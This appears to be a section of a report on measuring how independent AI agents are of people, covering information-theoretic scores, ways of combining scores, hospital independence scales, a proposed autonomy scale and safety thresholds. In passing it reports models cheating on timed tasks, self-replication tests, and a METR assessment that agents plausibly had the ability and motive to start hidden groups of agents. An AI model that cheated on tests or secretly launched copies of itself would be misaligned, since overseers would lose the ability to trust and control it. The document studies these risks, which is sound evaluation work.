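*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) measured agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent earned rewards for reproducing a repeating pattern of three symbols, which the researchers hid some of the time. They trained 30 agents at each of 11 settings, from always visible to always hidden. When the pattern was mostly hidden, agents had to rely on memory, and I(S′; S given E) made up most of the total information. Its share rose even though it fell in bits, because the total fell faster. Researchers reporting such a score should therefore give both the bits and the share.

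In another task, an agent collected food from the corners of a grid. When food rarely disappeared, the best strategy was always to head for it. The food's location then determined where the agent was going, so the information that only the agent had ended at zero. An agent can therefore get better at its task while its autonomy score falls.

Albantakis compared small networks that had evolved in simulation to follow a path. On a version of the 2008 measure, networks scored about 1 bit if their task required memory and about 0 if it didn't. The score depended very little on how each network worked inside. A causal version of the score, calculated by setting the networks to states they might never reach by themselves, varied considerably between networks that did the same task. The ordinary score may therefore reflect the task more than the agent.

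### Estimating probabilities from text

These methods are hard to apply accurately even to small agents. Ingel and colleagues sorted their pattern-learning agents' memory into 15 bins and estimated the probabilities from 600 time steps. The surroundings had six states, so there were 1,350 possible combinations of current memory, next memory and surroundings. With only 600 samples, even two unrelated variables with 15 equally likely values each would appear to share about a quarter of a bit of information.

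The problem is far worse for language, because long messages almost never repeat. If every message and every state of an agent occurs only once in the data, either one alone seems to predict the next state perfectly. The first split then attributes everything to the agent, and the second everything to the person. Grouping messages into categories avoids this, but the score then depends on which categories are used.

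*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) estimates entropy and mutual information in conversations between language models by counting tokens. These estimates are easy to calculate but ignore word order, so "Delete the old file and keep the new one" has the same counts as "Delete the new file and keep the old one".

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) converts text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then trains a program to estimate the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states of its environment. This measures the agent's control over its environment, not its independence from people, because an agent can have a lot of control over a website while following a person's instructions word for word.

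*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) comes closer to measuring dependence on people. It uses language models to estimate *semantic transfer entropy*, a measure of how much one speaker's words influence another's. Ordinary transfer entropy has the same formula as environmental determination. The method detected unequal influence between speakers in persuasion and argument, and the paper suggests using it on conversations between people and AI.

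A tester who only wants to know whether messages help doesn't need to estimate entropy. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tests messages between language-model agents by giving the receiver one of four things: the message for its current problem, a message of similar length for a different problem, a message it generated itself, or nothing. The second option is much like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling, because the receiver still gets a message but its content doesn't match the problem.

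The same design could work for human messages. Suppose an agent completes these shares of its tasks:

| Message the agent gets | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The engineer's message about this task | 80% |
| The engineer's message about another task | 60% |
| A message it wrote itself | 75% |
| None | 65% |

Withdrawing the messages lowers the agent's performance by 15 percentage points, but scrambling them lowers it by 20, because a misleading message is worse than none. The engineer adds only 5 points to what the agent achieves with its own notes. On real work, the tester would have to choose the swapped messages carefully, since the agent might carry out instructions meant for another project.

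## Whether the measures can be combined into one number

Anyone who wants a single number for an agent's independence has to combine measures that withdraw different inputs and count in different units:

| Measure | Input withdrawn | Unit | Type of scale | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Human help during a task | Hours of human expert time | Ratio for task length, but not for ability | When agents solve nearly all of the longest tasks |
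| Intervention rate | None, since people stay and testers count their actions | Interventions per task or session | Ratio for the count, but not for the help given | When people stop checking, or delegate different work |
| Self-funding ratio | The owner's money | Income divided by running cost | Ratio | When the accounts leave out human labour |
| Replication tests | Almost everything, within a test environment | Success rate, or copies made per copy lost | Ratio | When testers have already removed the obstacles |
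| People needed | All human labour, hypothetically | People, in total or per gigawatt | Ratio | Nobody can run the test on a whole economy |
| Removing a partner or nutrient from an organism | That partner or nutrient | Share of growth or fitness lost | Ratio | Agents have no equivalent of fitness |
| Metabolic independence score | None, since biologists read the genome | Pathway steps present, from 0 to 33 | Ordinal, as a measure of independence | When partial pathways earn credit but don't work |

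Two of these rows don't withdraw anything, so combining them with the results of withdrawal tests would mix guesses with measurements.

### Four rules for combining scores

Suppose an agent has *n* scores, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each between 0 and 1. There are four common ways to combine them:

- Weighted average: *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1
- Geometric mean: (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)
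- Product: *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ
- Minimum: the lowest of the scores

In a weighted average, a high score can make up for a low one. Low scores reduce a geometric mean more, and a single zero makes it zero. Multiplying the scores makes sense when each is the chance of passing one of several independent steps, as in a replication attempt. But the product of five scores of 0.9 is 0.59 and the product of ten is 0.35, so an agent looks less independent just because testers measured more things.

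The choice of rule can decide which agent comes first. In this invented example, each score is the share of a year's output that remains after people withdraw one input:

| | Corrections | Money | New passwords | Average | Geometric mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Agent Y | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
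| Agent Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

X has the best average, Y has the best geometric mean and Z has the best minimum. The product gives the same order as the geometric mean when every agent has the same number of scores. Changing the weights can have as much effect as changing the rule. If passwords get 60% of the weight and the other two inputs get 20% each, the averages become 0.44 for X, 0.48 for Y and 0.50 for Z, which reverses the order.

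The choice of units can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent has a 12-hour time horizon and a self-funding ratio of 0.5, while another has a 6-hour horizon and a ratio of 2. Adding the two numbers gives 12.5 and 8, so the first agent ranks higher. If we measure the horizon in 40-hour work weeks instead, the totals are 0.8 and 2.15, and the second agent ranks higher. Taking the minimum also reverses the ranking, from the second agent in hours to the first in weeks. Only multiplication keeps the same ranking here, because the second agent's product is twice the first's in either unit. The average and the minimum need scores in a common unit, such as the withdrawal ratio R over a stated period.

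### Liebig's law of the minimum

In the nineteenth century, the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised Carl Sprengel's rule that a plant's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to the plant's needs. Suppose a tonne of wheat needs 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus, and a field supplies 100 kg of nitrogen and 8 kg of phosphorus. The field has enough nitrogen for 5 tonnes but only enough phosphorus for 2, so the farmer harvests 2 tonnes, and adding nitrogen won't increase that. Averaging the two figures gives 3.5 tonnes, which overstates the harvest.

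An agent with plenty of money but no electricity cannot run. When an agent needs every input and none can replace another, the minimum is the right rule and the average is badly misleading. The minimum also shows which input people could withdraw to stop the agent.

Inputs can sometimes replace each other, as when an agent with money hires somebody to correct its work. The tester should then score each need by the agent's best way of meeting it, and take the minimum only across needs that have no substitute. Crops don't follow Liebig's law exactly either, since a plant short of two nutrients may respond to both.

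The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If an agent's true score is 0.6 for each of five inputs and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest measured score will be about 0.48 on average. Testing a sixth input can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Worse, the minimum gives every current agent the same score. People still run the power stations and make the chips, so over a long enough period the ratio for human labour in the supply chain is 0, and X, Y and Z all score 0. This score is correct but useless for choosing between them, and it is less informative than the name of the limiting input.

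Testers could avoid choosing a rule for combining the scores by withdrawing several inputs at once and measuring the output that remains. If removing an input never helps the agent, the result can't be higher than the lowest score from withdrawing one input at a time, and it could be much lower. Agent Y might keep 30% of its output without corrections, money or new passwords, or it might keep none because it had used money to replace the corrections when only those were withdrawn. A company could run this test on a copy of its own agent for a few weeks, but the test couldn't cover the loss of the chip industry.

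### How hospitals score a patient's independence

Doctors and nurses have been adding up independence scores for four decades. An American task force headed by Carl Granger and Byron Hamilton developed the Functional Independence Measure (FIM) in 1983, after reviewing 36 existing scales, according to *Comparing the Functional Independence Measure and the interRAI/MDS*. *Ideal timing to transfer from an acute care hospital* describes the FIM as based on the type and amount of human assistance a person requires for basic daily activities, so it measures need rather than ability in the abstract.

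It covers 18 activities. Thirteen are physical, such as eating, dressing and climbing stairs, and five are cognitive, such as memory and problem solving. Staff give each activity a level:

| Level | Help needed |
|---|---|
| 7, complete independence | None, and the patient is safe and reasonably quick |
| 6, modified independence | No person, but a device, extra time or extra care |
| 5, supervision | Someone stands by, gives prompts or sets things up |
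| 4, minimal assistance | The patient does at least 75% of the work |
| 3, moderate assistance | The patient does 50–74% |
| 2, maximal assistance | The patient does 25–49% |
| 1, total assistance | The patient does less than 25% |

Level 5 of the FIM, which records that someone has to be present even if they never step in, would be a useful addition to measures of AI agents. An agent's intervention rate doesn't reflect the time an engineer spends watching it without intervening.

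The total runs from 18 to 126, and very different patients can share a total. A patient who needs a little help with every activity, which is level 4, scores 72, and so does one who is fully independent in nine activities and totally dependent in the other nine. The first patient is a simplification, because *Which Factors Influence Functional Patients Improvements During Rehabilitation?* says that scores are never uniform across the activities. It concludes that staff should use the pattern of scores to plan each patient's care.

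Adding the levels also assumes that they are equally far apart, so Stevens's objection to averaging ordinal data applies directly. A patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 does more of the work, while one who moves from level 5 to level 6 no longer needs a person in the room. The second step probably matters far more to a family deciding whether someone can live alone.

Statisticians have tried to fix this with Rasch analysis, which estimates a patient's ability and each activity's difficulty on one scale. For an activity that a patient either can or can't do, the chance of success is:

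P = 1 / (1 + e^(*D* − *B*))

*B* is the patient's ability and *D* is the activity's difficulty. With seven levels, the model estimates a separate difficulty for each step between levels. Raising *B* by 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever the patient starts. On a test with 100 equally difficult items, raising ability one unit at a time takes a patient from 50 passes to 73, then 88, then 95. Seven more passes near the top therefore represent the same gain in ability as 23 more in the middle. *Modeling the Prospective Relationships of Impairment, Injury Severity, and Participation* put FIM scores on a linear scale in this way before analysing how people fared after brain injuries.

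Rasch analysis works only if the activities have the same relative difficulty for everybody. A person with a spinal cord injury may eat without help but be unable to climb a stair, while a person who has had a stroke may have moderate trouble with both. Lundgren-Nilsson, Tennant and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-diagnostic validity in a generic instrument*, tested whether relative difficulty differed by diagnosis in 471 patients, split equally among spinal cord injury, stroke and traumatic brain injury. They also rescored the FIM's seven levels where necessary. Rasch studies of the FIM have often found that neighbouring levels don't work as separate steps, so researchers have to merge some.

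The method would be much harder to apply to AI agents. Opening a bank account is easy for most adults and writing a compiler is very hard, but for a current agent it's the other way round. A scale that included both people and agents would have no single order of difficulty, and agents with different permissions might not share one either.

### The Autonomous AI Scale

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a composite for AI systems. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. The scale has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of the agent's stated probabilities, and economic throughput. The raw result *r* on each axis becomes a score between 0 and 1:

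*x* = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

*L* is a strong baseline, for instance a well-tuned language model, and *U* is a target such as the performance of an expert team. Results below *L* count as 0 and results above *U* count as 1. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean:

C = (*x*₁^*w*₁ × … × *x*₁₀^*w*₁₀)^(1/*W*)

*W* is the sum of the weights. Most axes have a weight of 1, but self-revision has a weight of 1.5. Physical action has a weight of 0.5, or 0 for agents that are only software.

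An agent's level depends on separate conditions, which Chojecki calls gates. These are the main ones:

| Level | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|
| AAI-0, fixed automation | Autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted work; no self-revision |
| AAI-1, language-model agent | Autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks; at least three tools; no self-revision |
| AAI-2, self-improving AI | Improves for seven days in a row; passes a maintenance test |
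| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | Improves in several fields; finds and installs a new kind of tool that helps |
| AAI-4, full AGI | Matches human professionals in every family of tasks; keeps passing both tests |

The maintenance test is a good withdrawal test. People stop fixing the agent while testers change the websites and software it relies on, and the agent has to keep at least 80% of its index for seven days. The length of the test matters because an agent that loses 20% every week would pass, but it would have only 38% of its index left after 30 days. The tool test also involves a withdrawal, because testers turn the new tool off and check that the improvement disappears.

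The index is weaker because a score of 0 on one axis makes the whole index 0. Agents at AAI-0 and AAI-1 have a self-revision score of 0 by definition, so an office macro and a capable coding agent that can't revise itself both have an index of 0. Even at higher levels, a small change in a score near zero can change the index greatly. If one axis with a weight of 1 scores 0.01 and all the others score 0.8, the index is 0.52, but it falls to 0 if that axis drops to 0.

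The choice of baseline *L* can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent scores 60 and 90 on two equally weighted axes, and another scores 70 and 75. With *L* at 0 and the upper anchor at 100, their geometric means are 0.73 and 0.72, so the first agent is ahead. If *L* rises to 50, the means become 0.40 and 0.45, and the second agent is ahead. Chojecki asks testers to publish the anchors and keep them fixed, which prevents cheating but doesn't make one choice of anchors more correct than another.

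A more basic flaw is that the autonomy axis counts actions without regard to whether the agent completes the task. It is the average number of uninterrupted actions per task, divided by a cap. With a cap of 100, an agent that finishes each task in ten actions scores 0.1, while one that takes 100 actions and fails scores 1. Chojecki also recommends publishing the share of tasks completed without human intervention, which would have made a better axis.

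An agent's level and index can also disagree, because an agent must meet every threshold for a level to reach it. AAI-3 requires an autonomy score of 0.75. A software agent that scores 0.74 on autonomy and 0.95 on every other axis has an index of 0.93 but can't get past AAI-2. Another agent that barely meets every threshold could reach AAI-3 with an index of only about 0.60.

Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 agent eventually becomes superintelligent under certain conditions, one of which is that every score below its threshold keeps rising by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources used. Any finite gap closes under that condition, so the proof adds little to the assumption. The examples that place present-day systems on the scale use synthetic experiments, and it isn't clear that anyone has applied the full scale to a real agent.

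The scale leaves out most of what an agent needs to operate independently of people. Its economic throughput axis measures good-quality tasks per dollar, so an agent can get the top score on it while someone else pays for everything. No axis covers legal identity or the supply of chips.

### Whether the measures move together

If every measure rose and fell together, people could use the cheapest one and ignore the rest. Tests of ability largely agree. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

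The ECI also predicts time horizons. Aigazine reports that it accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's results. Individual predictions can still be far off. The same calculation gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 2.6 hours, about half METR's own estimate.

Epoch AI points out that comparing models from different years makes such correlations look stronger than they are. Suppose two models come out in each of three years, and each model scores higher on both measures than any model from an earlier year. Within each year, the model that does better on one measure does worse on the other. The rank correlation across all six models is still 0.83, even though the two measures give opposite rankings of the same-year models a customer would be choosing between.

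Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives another reason for caution. METR's time horizon and the ECI both come from fitting logistic curves to test results. The logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the plain share of METR's tasks that the model solves, and each extra 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon. The horizon is therefore close to an ordinary test score on a different scale, so it isn't surprising that one summary of test scores predicts another.

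Progress on the two measures also sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates an acceleration of 90% for the ECI in April 2024 and 40% for METR's horizons in October 2024. It links this to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Lewis suspects that the tests also contributed. Many of the harder benchmarks that arrived in 2024 concentrate on reasoning and separate models more sharply, so the same real progress would raise scores more. METR's suite similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, but the two accelerations may not independently confirm each other.

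Measures of ability and measures of need diverge more easily. Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but the same model came 12th at running a simulated vending machine, and all five of the real businesses it started lost money. Inside OpenAI, the horizon for 50% success on delegated work more than doubled between March and October, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

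There is less evidence on replication. Claude got far better at Palisade's copying test in a year when its time horizon also grew a lot. But GPT-5.4 did no better on that test than Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, and GPT-5 passed fewer of the SOCK tasks than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replication scores seem to rise with general ability from one generation to the next but correlate only weakly with it among models of the same age. This pattern is uncertain because it is based on only a few models, some of which may refuse to copy themselves.

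### Thresholds in safety frameworks and laws

AI companies use measures like these to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, a measure close to a time horizon. More recent thresholds concern the speed of AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined its highest threshold for self-improvement partly as developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. According to Naam, Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of its progress.

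Outsiders struggle to check a threshold of that kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential Anthropic data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress on Anthropic's own capability index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence.

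A speed-up of 1.9 is close to a doubling, so it matters whether a point on the index represents the same improvement at every level. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, so that the second gain is 1.9 times the first. If we replace each value *x* with log₂(*x* − 90), the second gain is slightly smaller than the first. If we replace it with 2^(*x*/10), the second gain is 5.5 times the first. All three versions rank the AI models in the same order. Lewis argues that benchmark data alone can't show which version is right, because the spacing between scores comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. A threshold for acceleration therefore needs evidence from outside the index, such as how long a fixed research task takes with and without AI.

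Time horizons would be awkward thresholds for a different reason, which is that they depend heavily on how cheating is scored and how accurate the human task times are. A company might promise extra security once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that threshold if METR counts its cheating as failure, and well above it if METR discards those runs. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of up to that size, a measured horizon of 20 hours could be anything from 9 to 46 hours.

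Such an error has a smaller effect on when a model reaches the threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by a little over four months. A company could allow for that by taking its precautions at a horizon of 17 hours instead of 40.

Laws mostly use cruder measures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. Regulators can count calculations before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can't lower the count by making the model act less capable. But the same model could power an agent that asks before every action or one that runs alone for a month, so the count doesn't measure an agent's independence. The EU's Act also lets officials consider a model's level of autonomy when they designate further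 models, but it doesn't specify how to measure autonomy.

### One index or several scores

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in the first half of 2026, doesn't give an overall number. METR examined the capabilities of the companies' internal models, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals that people intend) and the monitoring around them. It then assessed one scenario and concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. An average could not have supported that conclusion, because the danger depends on all three factors together. Excellent monitoring and a strong motive, for example, don't average out to a medium risk.

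METR (2025) had also planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. That suits measuring need, because the same model can depend on twenty people in one company and only one in another that has automated its approvals.

For practical decisions, a profile of separate scores is better. A manager who wants to leave agent X alone for a weekend needs to know whether it will ask for a new password before Monday, and its average of 0.67 doesn't show that. A profile would show that passwords are the problem, so the manager could create them on Friday. An index is better for following broad trends across hundreds of models, where errors in individual scores matter less and no one will read ten separate scores for each model.

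Profiles also have drawbacks. A company can advertise only its best score, so the tester should choose the inputs and periods before seeing any results. Separate thresholds also make false alarms more likely. If a company checks ten scores and each has an independent 5% chance of crossing its threshold by mistake, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. The company could repeat a test before acting on it, but if the score that crossed its threshold is for replication, it might be wiser to take precautions first and repeat the test afterwards.
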